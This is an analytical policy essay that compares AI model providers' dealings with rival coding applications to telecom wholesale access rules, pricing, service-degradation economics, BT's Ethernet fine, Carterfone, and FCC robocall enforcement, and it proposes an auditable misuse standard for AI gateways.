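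Buying a model through a cloud platform may only change which competitor can see the buyer's prompts. Google logs the prompts its customers send to Claude Fable, and it also sells Antigravity, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. Google promises to use the logs only to look for abuse, but Cursor can't easily verify this.

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new data retention rules, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Microsoft resells Claude, but its GitHub Copilot competes with Claude Code, so its programmers' prompts could be useful to Anthropic's product team. That risk could explain the decision, but a general concern about confidential data could explain it equally well.

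### Hashed identifiers

Hashing a user's email address, as OpenAI advises, does not fully hide the user's identity. If Cursor and a provider use the same hashing method, the same address produces the same code for both. The provider could therefore hash its own customers' addresses and compare the results with Cursor's codes to find out which of those customers also use Cursor.

Cursor can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each address before hashing it. But if every application has its own key, a person who uses both Cursor and Windsurf has two unrelated codes, and the provider can't connect them. A shared method would let the provider connect them, but it would also expose each company's customer list. An independent body could instead hold the keys, match users across services, and tell the provider only that someone the provider had banned was back. That body would have to be very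 secure, because it would know who uses every application.

Codes can't stop a banned user from registering again under a new email address, so resellers still have to check who their customers are. OpenAI's approval rule for gateways could help, as could know-your-customer laws like those in telecoms.

### Records that stay with the customer

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another compromise, in which the customer can store its traffic in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches that traffic for signs of serious misuse across sessions and accounts and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the prompts. Cognition, whose coding agent Devin competes with Claude Code, welcomed the design because its customers' data and identities would stay with Cognition.

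This works well when the customer is the victim, as when a criminal has stolen a bank employee's login. But when the customer is at fault or profits from the abuse, the warning goes to the company with the most reason to ignore it. OpenAI's similar system at least tells OpenAI's staff the type and severity of the misuse. Anthropic limits its version to customers it considers eligible. This should keep out dubious gateways, but it also means a rival needs Anthropic's approval to keep its data from Anthropic.

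The system wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, AWS is exempting eligible customers from retention until December 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced retention because checking each request separately misses the most sophisticated attacks, so until then it accepts the risk of missing those attacks in requests from some of its largest customers.

### Data walls and outside auditors

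A provider that keeps a rival's data can restrict which employees see it. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged content, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. This is a sensible protection, but the log can't record what a reviewer later tells a colleague. These restrictions also can't cover everything, because Anthropic's sales staff have to know how much Cursor spends on Claude, and that alone indicates how fast Cursor is growing.

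An outside auditor could check the log to see whether anyone who works on Claude Code had opened Cursor's traffic. It could also check whether Anthropic responded in the same way to, say, 100 flagged violations at competitors and 100 similar ones at other companies, a comparison missing from the public record of cut-offs. It could publish the result without revealing any customer's prompts to the public or to a competitor. To catch mislabelled models, it could buy access from resellers under an ordinary name and run fingerprint tests. These tests would be easier if providers offered an official way to verify a model's identity, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

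The auditor would have to be free of any dependence on the provider's funding, or at least on its goodwill. It would also need records from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because much of the traffic through their platforms never reaches the model's developer.

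## What telecom wholesale rules did about refusal, price and poor service

Someone has to decide what a provider owes its rivals, even when there is good evidence of how it treats them. Telecom regulators have worked on that question for decades. A local phone company owned the wires into nearly every home in its area and also sold phone service over them. Competitors usually had to rent those wires from it to reach the same customers, much as Cursor buys Claude from Anthropic, which also makes the competing Claude Code.

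Building a second set of wires was rarely worthwhile. In a survey of network industries, Armstrong and Sappington explain that economies of scale can make having many producers uneconomic, although some competition may still help discipline the incumbent (the established company). Regulators in the United States and Britain therefore made incumbents share their networks.

### The access duties of the 1996 Act

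Most local phone companies in the United States once had exclusive rights to their areas. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended that legal protection and gave incumbents three main duties towards competitors:

- Interconnection: linking the two networks so that customers of one company can call customers of the other
- Unbundling: renting out parts of the network separately, such as the loop, which is the wire between a customer and the local exchange
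- Resale: selling the incumbent's own retail services at a wholesale discount, so that a competitor can offer them under its own name

An AI law modelled on the resale duty might require OpenAI to let other companies sell ChatGPT under their own brands. An unbundling duty would be closer to requiring OpenAI to sell access to its GPT models without the ChatGPT app, which it already does voluntarily. Interconnection has no obvious equivalent, because people who use Claude don't need to reach people who use GPT.

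The Act required incumbents to provide unbundled access on terms that were "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory", according to the text on OpenJurist, and left the companies to negotiate the details. According to Mini's *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets*, either company had from the 135th to the 160th day after the competitor's request to ask the state's regulators to arbitrate. The regulators had to settle every open issue within nine months of the competitor's request. But the Act set no penalty if they were late, and no deadline for the companies to turn the ruling into a contract.

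The unbundling duty later became much narrower. A federal appeals court struck down important parts of the FCC's rules in 2004, and the next year the FCC stopped requiring incumbents to rent out switching (the equipment that directs calls) for homes and small businesses. Competitors that owned little equipment and had combined rented loops with rented switching could no longer rely on that business model. The FCC relaxed more of these duties in 2019 and 2020, though the general duty is still in its rules, which Lexaris' *47 CFR Part 51* reproduces. A coding company that relied on a legal right to use Claude would face a similar risk, because a regulator could later narrow or remove that right.

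### Two ways to set the price of access

A duty to supply has little effect if the incumbent can charge whatever it likes. One answer is the efficient component pricing rule, which the economist William Baumol championed. It sets the price of access at the cost of providing it plus the profit the incumbent loses when a competitor takes the customer.

Suppose an incumbent charges 100 per customer for phone service. Providing network access costs it 30, and retail work such as billing and marketing costs another 40, so it makes a profit of 30. Under the rule, it charges competitors 60 for access, which covers the 30 cost and the 30 profit. A competitor with retail costs of 35 would have total costs of 95 and could enter the market, but one with retail costs of 45 would need 105 and would stay out. Only companies that do the retail work more cheaply than the incumbent can make a profit.

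The rule also protects the incumbent's existing profit, however large it is. The incumbent earns 30 whether it serves the customer or sells access to someone else, and little pushes the retail price below about 95.

With cost-based pricing, access costs competitors only 30. If several of them have retail costs of 40, competition can push the retail price down towards 70. The disadvantage is that while the price is still near 100, a company with retail costs of 60 can also make money, even though it is less efficient at retail than the incumbent.

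The 1996 Act used both approaches. It based the price of network parts on cost, but it based resale discounts on the retail costs an incumbent avoids by selling wholesale. In the example, that discount is 40, so a reseller pays 60, the same as under Baumol's rule.

The two methods also give the same access price if competition or regulation has already removed the incumbent's excess profit. At a retail price of 70, the lost profit is zero and the access price is 30 under both. The choice of method would therefore matter less in AI if competition kept the prices of tools like Claude Code close to cost.

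### When the price leaves out safeguards

A regulator that sets a cost-based price must decide which costs to include. Suppose a model provider spends 30 a year answering one user's requests, and another 5 screening them for misuse and investigating suspicious accounts. If the regulator sets the price at 30, the provider loses 5 on every user who comes through Cursor. It can't raise the price, but it can break even by no longer screening Cursor's traffic or investigating its accounts.

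A price of 35 would remove the loss, but the provider could still keep the extra 5 by screening less. Cursor might not complain, because screening mostly brings it delays and blocked users. An unregulated provider can also save money by screening less, but unlike a provider with a fixed price, it can charge more to customers who want strong safeguards, such as hospitals and banks.

The regulator could instead let the provider charge its rivals for whatever it spends on safety. The provider might then overspend to raise their costs, a version of the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described. It would be better to let the provider recover a set amount and have an outside auditor confirm that it does the work, although someone would have to decide how much screening is enough.

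Training also makes the cost of a model hard to define. Telecom regulators could consult engineering estimates of a phone network's running costs, such as the Hatfield Model, which Mini uses to compare companies. People could dispute those estimates, but they covered familiar equipment such as loops and switches. A fair price for Claude would have to cover a share of the cost of training it, and perhaps of failed experiments, because nobody would train models if they could recover only the cost of answering requests.

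### Why poor service replaced refusal

Once the law required incumbents to supply their competitors at a low price, an open refusal was easy to prove, but a late connection or a faulty line was much easier to excuse. The low price also gave incumbents more reason to provide poor service, because they earned little from the customers their competitors served.

Economides (1998), in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*, analyses a company that controls an essential input and competes with the firms that buy it. The company can raise those firms' costs through delays or poor quality, but earns nothing directly from doing so.

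The table applies Economides' formulas to the phone example, with one competitor as efficient as the incumbent. Each company chooses how much to sell, and the retail price is 130 minus their combined sales. Without the competitor, the incumbent would charge 100.

| Access price | Extra cost imposed on the competitor | Retail price | Incumbent's profit | Competitor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
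| 30 | 0 | 90 | 400 | 400 |
| 30 | 15 | 95 | 625 | 100 |
| 30 | 30 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 95 | 775 | 100 |
| 45 | 15 | 100 | 900 | 0 |

If the incumbent serves its competitor so badly that the competitor sells nothing, it gains 500 when access is priced at 30. It gains only 125 when access is priced at 45, because it then loses profitable sales of access.

Economides proves that the incumbent gains from giving its competitor poor service at any access price, as long as the competitor still sells something. Each extra sale by the competitor earns the incumbent a profit on access, but it also pushes down the retail price, and the incumbent loses more on its own customers than it earns on access. This holds even if the incumbent's retail business is less efficient than the competitor's. But the incumbent has no reason to worsen service for everyone, including its own retail business.

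In the model in *Discriminatory Dealing with Downstream Competitors* (Reiffen, Schumann and Ward, 1997), however, the incentive to discriminate falls as the regulated price rises. In Besanson's equations for AI, too, a provider that earns more from access serves its rivals better. A low access price therefore helps consumers only if regulators can also stop the incumbent from degrading the service.

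A check on prices alone misses poor service. Some regulators have used imputation, which requires the incumbent's retail price to cover the access price plus its retail costs. In the third row of the table, that minimum is 30 + 40, or 70. The test leaves out the 30 in costs that the incumbent imposed through bad service, so the incumbent passes by charging 100 even though its competitor can't sell anything.

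Other economists disagreed that an incumbent always profits from giving rivals poor service. Sibley and Weisman argued in 1998 that a local phone company entering the long-distance market could lose more in access charges than it gained in long-distance sales, especially while its share of that market was small. Mandy compared the competing models in 2000 and concluded that it depends on factors such as the profit on access and the efficiency of the incumbent's retail business.

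Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about customers. In Economides' model, every company sells an identical service, so a sale by one lowers the price for all. Cursor and Claude Code aren't identical. If a programmer would sooner switch to GPT within Cursor than leave Cursor, Anthropic would lose access revenue by serving Cursor badly and gain nothing. Economides' model also leaves out any penalty for being caught giving a rival poor service.

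### How American phone companies behaved

The 1996 Act accidentally set up a good test of whether incentives matter. The Bell companies, which had inherited AT&T's local networks, couldn't sell long-distance service to their local customers until they opened their local markets to competition. GTE, the largest of the other local companies, could already sell it. Both had the same duties to supply competitors, but only the Bell companies could gain the right to sell long-distance service by cooperating.

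Mini compared how GTE and the Bell companies treated AT&T, which was trying to enter local markets across the country. In 22 states, AT&T negotiated with both GTE and a Bell company under the same state regulators. It took AT&T an estimated 462 days to get an approved contract with a Bell company and 853 days with GTE. By March 1999, AT&T still lacked an approved contract with GTE in 10 of those states and with a Bell company in two.

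In 16 of the 22 states, GTE also sued before the regulators had finished their work, and courts dismissed 13 of those suits as premature. The Bell companies sued early in three states. These suits don't seem to have delayed the contracts much, but they signaled to AT&T that competing with GTE would be expensive.

GTE generally asked for tougher prices, too. The arbitrators didn't give it better terms than they gave the Bell companies. But in states where GTE made tougher demands, the Bell company also tended to get a better deal, so GTE's resistance may have raised costs for competitors throughout the state.

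AT&T supplied the data on its negotiations and helped pay for the research, so the results call for some caution. GTE's areas were also smaller and more rural, so AT&T may have tried less hard to enter them. But AT&T usually approached GTE and the Bell company within days of each other. Where the two companies' areas were fairly similar, it still reached agreement with the Bell company sooner, by two months in California and six in Texas. After accounting for differences between the markets, Mini also found more competition in Bell areas on three of four measures, all except resale to households.

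The comparison suggests that a legal duty works better if the supplier also wants something from the regulator. A government could, for instance, make a model provider's eligibility for public contracts depend on how it treats competing applications. But such a reward is a much weaker incentive once the company has it. By September 2002, the Bell companies had permission to sell long-distance in fifteen states, according to *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers*.

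Reiffen and colleagues looked for degraded quality in mobile phone service. In the early 1990s, each American city had two mobile companies, and the FCC reserved one of the two licences for a local landline company. The landline company therefore usually owned most of one mobile company while connecting calls for both. More than 90% of mobile calls ended on a landline. Regulators capped the price of connection, required equal treatment, and made the landline company run its mobile business separately.

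The study used 1991 prices for 560 mobile systems in 293 metropolitan areas and a 1995 survey of about 20,000 people. It compared cities by how much of the landline network the dominant company owned. Owning the switches where mobile and landline networks met gave the company more power to harm the independent mobile firm. Owning more of the ordinary local exchanges probably made it easier to coordinate the two networks.

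Customer satisfaction with mobile service and the number of subscribers were lower where one company owned more of the connecting switches, and higher where it owned more of the local exchanges. In the largest markets, the two estimated effects on satisfaction nearly cancelled out (−0.064 for connecting switches and +0.055 for exchanges). Prices were higher where the landline company owned more of its mobile affiliate.

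This is reasonable but indirect evidence of discrimination. The survey results combined the two mobile companies in each city, so they can't show that the independent one got worse service. The conclusion also assumes that connecting switches mainly measure the power to discriminate. If the interpretation is right, formal separation and an equal-treatment rule didn't fully prevent discrimination, and a ban on integration would have deprived customers of some benefits.

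### Deadlines and compensation at BT

British regulators tried to make poor service expensive for BT, the country's former telephone monopoly. BT sells other telecom companies high-capacity business lines called Ethernet services. Its network business, Openreach, had to deliver each line by the 30th working day unless the customer agreed to wait longer. BT owed the customer a month's rental for each day a line was late, up to 60 days, so the most it could owe on one line was five years' rental.

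The contract contained an exception called "Deemed Consent". BT describes it as an agreed process that let Openreach reschedule a delivery in specific circumstances beyond its control, such as when it was waiting for permission to dig on private land. BT could then treat the customer as having agreed to the delay and owe no compensation.

The *Confirmation Decision under Section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2017) from Ofcom, the British telecom regulator, found that BT had abused the Deemed Consent exception. In 2013 and 2014, when BT faced large bills for late lines, it frequently applied the exception after the fact to reduce what it owed, even on orders it had already completed. Ofcom fined BT £42 million, reduced from £60 million because BT admitted liability and settled. Reuters' *BT fined record 42 million pounds for business-line installation errors* (2017) put the likely compensation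 to other companies at around £300 million, about seven times the fine.

Ofcom fined BT in March 2017, more than four years after the misconduct began in January 2013. It had opened its investigation only in November 2015, after a dispute between BT and Vodafone raised concerns. An Ofcom official told the BBC that BT's information had sometimes arrived late or incomplete, which slowed the regulator down (*BT fined record £42m for late installations*, 2017).

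Compensation also didn't stop service from getting worse. Ofcom found that Openreach's Ethernet performance had declined materially since 2011, so in 2016 it added six quality requirements. Under one of them, BT could take longer than 159 working days on at most 3% of orders, after adjusting for delays caused by customers. According to Ofcom, BT missed that target in the first year and admitted the breach.

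A regulator could set comparable targets for AI, such as how quickly a model responds or how many days after launch it is released to rival applications. Response times would be easier to check than phone installations, because both companies' computers can record every request. The provider would need an allowance for safety checks, but a company can misuse a sensible allowance to avoid paying, as BT did. Requiring the provider to record its reason at the time it delays a request would make that harder.

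### The separation of Openreach

Britain also changed how BT was organised. In 2005, BT gave Ofcom legally binding undertakings to run its local network through a separate division, Openreach. For important products, Openreach had to offer BT's competitors the same service as BT's own retail businesses, at the same price and through the same ordering systems. In March 2017, the BBC reported, BT agreed to make Openreach a distinct company with its own staff, management and strategy, though BT still owned it.

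BT broke the Ethernet rules while the 2005 undertakings were in force. The main finding was that BT had avoided paying compensation, not that it had favoured its own retail businesses, so the case is weak evidence that its network division wasn't separate enough. Separation reduces a network company's reason to harm rivals, but a company with few competitors can still save money by giving everyone slow or poor service.

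An AI version of the 2005 undertakings might require the Claude Code team to use the same API as Cursor, with the same limits and launch dates. That would make unequal treatment easier to see without breaking up Anthropic, but it would also prevent some useful cooperation between the people who train Claude and the people who build Claude Code. *Recent Empirical Evidence on Discrimination by Regulated Firms* (Reiffen and Ward, 2002) describes the same trade-off in telecoms, where separation can prevent discrimination but loses the savings from running related businesses together.

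### Investment

Opponents of access rules have long argued that companies won't build networks they have to share cheaply. Suppose a new network costs 100 and has an even chance of earning 220 or nothing. On average it earns 110, so it's worth building. If a regulator makes the owner share a successful network at a price that returns only the original 100, the average falls to 50 and nobody builds it. A regulator can avoid this by allowing a higher return on risky projects, but it has to estimate the risk after the project has succeeded.

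*Structural Simulation of Facility Sharing* (Zarakas, 2005), a consultancy's simulation of American local phone markets, predicted that keeping the price of unbundled network parts at its existing level, or lowering it further, would noticeably reduce future investment in data services. The study did not measure what companies actually did.

Cheap access can also help competitors to invest later. Resale lets a company find customers before it spends anything on a network, and those customers can then pay for one. Cursor did something similar when it attracted users with other companies' models before releasing one with SpaceX. In local telephony, though, this process started slowly. At the end of 1998, almost three years after the Act, the incumbents in Mini's data were reselling only about 1% of their household lines through competitors, and about three times that share of their business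 lines.

Requiring companies to share at cost could discourage investment more in AI than in telecom, because a model loses its value much faster than a buried cable. A provider that had to share a new model at cost from the first day might never recover its training costs. Ramzanali and Rajan's proposed neutrality rule avoids most of this problem because it doesn't set prices.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

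The most important difference is that the local phone company usually had no serious competitor for its wires. Cursor can buy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so a provider that serves it badly may lose it as a customer. Much of the case for the 1996 Act's duties doesn't apply to a market where suppliers compete.

Competition among suppliers protects buyers only partly, however. Bourreau, Hombert and colleagues (2010), in *Upstream Competition between Vertically Integrated Firms*, show that several integrated companies can offer an identical input and still charge more than it costs them. A company that supplies a rival earns money from the rival's sales, so it competes less aggressively for the rival's customers. The other integrated companies benefit from that restraint, so they may prefer not to undercut the supplier and take over its contract. Bourreau and colleagues find this outcome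 more likely when competition for end users is fierce, as it is in coding tools. The result is higher prices and partial foreclosure, rather than the total dependence phone companies' rivals faced.

Models also change much faster than phone networks. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Fable 5 in June. If Cursor had to wait 853 days for access to a new model, as AT&T did for GTE's network, the model would be obsolete before the contract was ready. Even the nine months that the 1996 Act gave state regulators would often be too long. An AI access rule would need standard terms that apply on the day of release, with disputes settled afterward.

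Good service is also much harder to define for an AI model than for a phone line. An engineer can check whether a phone line works by the 30th day and measure its faults. A model can respond instantly and still give a worse answer than it could have. Anthropic planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users, and measures of speed or availability would not have detected the change.

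Finally, a phone company carries messages that other people write, though it has to deal with harmful calls and with equipment that could damage its network. A model can itself write a fraudulent message or work out how to attack a hospital's computers. A regulator can reasonably assume that faster delivery of an Ethernet line is better for the customer and harmless to everyone else. If Claude answers some of Cursor's users slowly, or refuses to answer them, the regulator has to find out what they asked for before it can call that poor service.

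## How telecom law assigns responsibility for harmful traffic

A phone company that must serve its rivals may have to carry traffic it considers dangerous. AT&T, which ran most of the American phone system until 1984, argued that it could protect the network only by controlling everything attached to it. The FCC eventually replaced AT&T's judgement with a public standard. The agency has since tried a similar approach with carriers that let illegal robocalls (automated calls) through.

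### Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. AT&T's tariff, its published terms of service, banned attachments that the phone company hadn't supplied, and the FCC sided with AT&T. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956), holding that customers may use their phones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

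AT&T then changed its tariff but kept a ban on devices that linked the phone network to other communication systems. One such device was the Carterfone, which Texas inventor Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. An operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle so that someone on an oil rig could talk by radio to a person on an ordinary phone. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used it, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*.

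AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. It said that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the makers of that equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Anthropic could make much the same argument about Claude and the companies that resell it.

The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected the argument for banning harmless devices because nobody had shown that such a ban was necessary. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and exclude devices that caused harm. It could revise the standards if it improved the network, and equipment makers would have to meet the new ones.

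Some of AT&T's concern was genuine. A badly designed device can send a dangerous voltage down a line or interfere with other people's calls. In 1974 the FCC took up a dispute over an answering machine on the assumption that its four batteries couldn't hurt the network. History of Computer Communications reports that the machine turned out to have a design fault that could cause harm in some circumstances.

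But AT&T's ban went much further than safety required. It covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, while the phone companies allowed their own connecting equipment. In 1967, AT&T's chairman, H. I. Romnes, accepted that suitable buffer devices could keep attached equipment from affecting other users.

### From AT&T's judgement to a public test

After losing the Carterfone case, AT&T wrote a new tariff that let customers attach more of their own equipment. Critics told the FCC that the tariff still banned customers' own signalling units, such as dials, even harmless ones. AT&T also required many customers to connect outside equipment through a protective device supplied by the phone company. This raised the cost of buying from AT&T's competitors, even when their equipment was already safe.

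In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme under Part 68 of its rules. Once a manufacturer had tested its product against published limits, such as those on signal power, and registered it, customers could plug it into the network without the phone company's protective device. The rules defined harm narrowly, as danger to phone workers, damage to equipment, billing faults, or worse service for other people.

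Part 68 worked well because a laboratory could measure most of what mattered about a device before anyone used it. The danger of an AI application depends on who is using it, which a laboratory can't measure in advance. The Supreme Court of California read the Carterfone decision as requiring actual harm to the network, or at least a probability of it, before a company could ban a device. An AI provider worried about a rare but catastrophic attack would find that test hard to meet.

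### Why carriers had little reason to police calls

Part 68 protected the network from harmful equipment, but it didn't cover what people said over the phone. Phone companies were common carriers, so they had to serve the public on equal terms. It seemed unfair to hold them liable for messages they hadn't written and couldn't freely refuse to carry.

In 1974 New York's highest court applied this reasoning to New York Telephone, which had leased equipment to a man who used it to play defamatory recordings to callers. The company knew about the recordings and kept serving him, but the court held that it hadn't published them. The FCC later said that a carrier would be liable for illegal telemarketing calls only if it was highly involved, or if it had actual notice of the illegal use and failed to act.

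A rule based on actual notice gives a carrier a reason not to examine its traffic for fraud, because finding any would force it to act or risk liability. If it never looks, it stays protected and keeps the revenue. The FCC also generally forbade carriers to block calls, and began to relax that policy only in the 2010s.

Phone companies investigated abuse when they were the ones losing money. In the Fifth Circuit case *Hanna v. United States* (1968), AT&T and a subsidiary had tracked down a customer they suspected of using a "blue box", which let people make long-distance calls without paying. The companies were technically able to find abuse, but they had much less reason to look for scams, which earned them money.

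A law that required OpenAI to supply every gateway would give it a good argument for the kind of legal protection phone companies have. Its argument would be weaker than theirs, though, because its model generates the answers. If lawmakers still granted the protection, OpenAI would have less reason to monitor the gateways it trusted least.

### The robocall rules

Current rules on illegal calls give every company along the route some responsibility. Suppose a scammer places a million calls through a small internet phone company, which hands them to a larger carrier, which passes them to the victims' mobile companies. The small phone company is in the position of an AI gateway. Phone regulators call the companies nearer the caller "upstream", but in AI the word refers to the model provider.

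The small company first has to sign each call. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which most carriers had to adopt by June 2021, it attaches an encrypted record containing its name, the calling number and a grade. An A means it knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use that number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it vouches for neither. The victim's mobile company can verify the signature and use the information to decide whether to block the call.

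The small company must also appear in the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register that the FCC opened in 2021. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts more than 11,000 filings. Each filing describes a company and its plan for preventing illegal calls, and the company must certify every year that the information is correct. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from companies that aren't in the database.

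Besides being listed, the company that originates a call must know its customers and take effective measures to stop them from making illegal calls. The larger carrier must take reasonable steps to ensure that the small company isn't sending it a high volume of illegal traffic. If someone reports a suspicious call, an industry group traces it back by asking each carrier where the call came from, and each has 24 hours to answer.

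Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls displayed a phone number that belonged to someone else. Lingo Telecom had signed them with an A-level attestation, relying on its customer's assurance that it had the right to use the numbers. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half the fine the FCC had proposed, and to check its customers and upstream carriers more carefully.

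The FCC's case against Lingo depended on whether the company had a proper basis for the grade it gave, not on whether it knew what the recording said or how someone had made it. That is much easier for a regulator to decide than whether a carrier should have recognised an illegal message. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites the Lingo order among the sources for its proposal to tighten carriers' duties.

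### Removing a carrier

The FCC must give a carrier notice before removing it from the database. For most faulty filings, it first explains the problem and gives the carrier a chance to fix it. If the carrier doesn't, the FCC issues an order allowing 14 more days before it removes the filing. When the violation appears wilful, the FCC can instead give a single 10-day notice. A removed carrier can't file again without the consent of two FCC bureaus.

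Other carriers then have to refuse its calls, usually within two days. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) gave carriers directly connected to Belthrough 48 hours to stop taking its traffic, apart from certain emergency calls, after Belthrough didn't answer the agency's notice of suspected illegal calls.

The steps before removal can take much longer. On April 2, 2026, the FCC wrote to the company Digital Solutions about its filing. *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (Keith, 2026) reported the order to cut it off on October 6, six months later.

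Most of the more than 1,400 removals between January 2025 and July 2026 came in August 2025. The FCC (2025) removed 185 companies on August 6, saying they had apparently taken part in illegal campaigns or failed to help investigators, and another 1,203 on August 25. TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) puts the two groups at about 13.7% of the filings in the database.

The FCC removed the 1,203 companies because their filings lacked required information. A company that can't describe its safeguards may well have none, but its removal doesn't mean it was caught helping scammers. The FCC has also provisionally readmitted some removed companies. In March 2026, it told 35 of them to correct their filings or face removal again.

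Recent removals have been smaller and more closely tied to the companies' conduct. The FCC cut off 14 companies around the start of September 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *The FCC wants consumers to rate their telecom’s anti-robocall protections*). On November 13 it removed eight more for ignoring multiple traceback requests (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

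### Whether the rules reduced robocalls

Americans received 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, down slightly from 52.8 billion in 2024, according to YouMail, which makes call-blocking software. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* notes that the annual total had stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years.

Monthly robocall volume fell from about 5 billion in April 2025 to just under 3.8 billion in October, two months after the FCC acted, but the mass removals can't explain about half of that decline. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) shows that volume had fallen every month since April. By July, before the first removals, it was already down to roughly 4.35 billion.

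Volume then rose back to about 4.35 billion calls in July 2026, although the total for the previous 12 months, 48.7 billion, was the lowest since September 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). The removals may have helped, but these figures don't separate their effect from that of other changes. They also include legal calls, such as appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up about half of the July 2026 total.

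The mass removals may have missed the carriers responsible for most illegal calls. The FCC cites an analysis by ZipDX, a conference-calling company, in which 25 carriers, about 0.2% of the companies in the database, accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined. A regulator could therefore remove a thousand small companies with incomplete paperwork and hardly reduce the number of scam calls.

Signatures have also been less useful than their design suggests. According to a comment the FCC quotes, 89.4% of calls from the ten companies that generated the most robocalls carried an A. A valid signature proves which company signed the call, but not that the company told the truth about its customer. Some calls also lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment, which eight of the groups covered in TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* raised as a problem.

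The FCC still considers the system effective when carriers implement it properly, but acknowledges that some don't. Consumer Reports (2026) interprets the agency's latest proposal as an admission that the industry's self-regulation has failed. Removed companies can also try to return under other names. The FCC suspects that some people create "dummy" filings in advance so that a removed carrier can quickly resume business. It is considering whether to require a bond or bank guarantee from new carriers.

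### Who decides on exclusion

The rules let a small carrier connect only if it meets a public standard, and the FCC decides whether to remove it from the network. A large competitor can't make other carriers refuse its calls just by declaring it unsafe. An FCC order applies to all carriers at once, so the excluded company can't move to a more lenient carrier.

The same approach could cover exclusion based on ownership. In December 2025 the FCC ordered three companies tied to China's state-owned carriers to explain why their listings weren't against the public interest. The companies could respond to a government agency, whereas Anthropic itself decides which Chinese-owned companies to refuse.

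In practice, regulators and competitors share responsibility. The STI-GA (2026), an industry body, sets the policies for issuing and withdrawing the credentials that carriers need to sign calls, although it attributes many of its 2025 changes to FCC orders. The FCC's proposed rules would also give carriers more responsibility by requiring them to collect and verify information about each upstream company, monitor its traffic, and drop any company likely to be a source of illegal calls. According to the National Law Review, the proposed test is whether these decisions are "objectively reasonable".

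A large carrier could abuse that duty to get rid of a small competitor, but so far the FCC has been more worried about carriers that tolerate bad customers. One company said in comments to the agency that originating carriers are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Consumer advocates told the FCC that carriers kept accepting scam calls from SK Teleco after repeated tracebacks had identified it as the source. The FCC removed SK Teleco in June 2026.

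Like telecom carriers, AI providers have a reason to tolerate a profitable customer, but they may also want to exclude a rival. A duty on Anthropic to drop any customer it reasonably considered dangerous would correct the first problem but could make the second worse. The telecom approach would therefore suit AI better if the final decision stayed with the regulator.

### A checkable standard for AI misuse

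An AI regulator could copy several of the robocall rules quite closely. The table compares what an outsider would have to check.

| Phone rule | Possible AI equivalent | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers appear in a public database | Gateways appear in a public register | Yes |
| Each call carries a signature and a grade | Each request carries a signed user code and a grade for how well the gateway knows the user | Yes for the signature; the grade needs an audit |
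| Carriers answer traceback requests within 24 hours | Gateways identify or block a flagged user within 24 hours | Yes |
| Carriers know their customers | Gateways verify users' identities, more strictly for dangerous models | Mostly, from records |
| Carriers prevent illegal calls | Gateways prevent misuse | Often not |

OpenAI's safety identifiers already link requests to individual users, but they don't show whether the gateway has checked who those users are. A grade could show this, with A for a verified identity, B for an account with a working payment method, and C for an anonymous user. A provider could then refuse C-grade requests for a model like Astra and apply the same rule to its own products.

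Gateways would be tempted to give everyone an A, as some phone companies do. An auditor could catch this by choosing accounts at random and asking for their identity records. If a tenth of a gateway's A grades were false, a random sample of 50 A grades would include at least one false grade more than 99% of the time. An honest gateway would occasionally make mistakes too, so the rule would need to allow for a few errors.

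The last row of the table is much harder because a signature can't establish that a call is legal, and the FCC hasn't found a simple test for legality either. In 2023 it declined to adopt a rule holding carriers liable whenever they "knew or should have known" that a call was illegal, because it thought that standard was unrealistic and likely to disrupt the market. It is now asking whether to reconsider. Misuse of AI is at least as hard to define, because an attacker and a hired security tester can send identical requests.

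A misuse standard for AI could therefore be about as easy to check as a call signature if it covered what companies do about misuse, but not if it required a judgment on every request. A regulator could exclude a gateway for refusing to answer questions about a flagged user without deciding whether that user had committed a crime. Such a standard would work against careless gateways and those built around anonymity, but it would do little about a verified user who turns out to be dangerous or an application maker that follows every procedure and still misses an attack.

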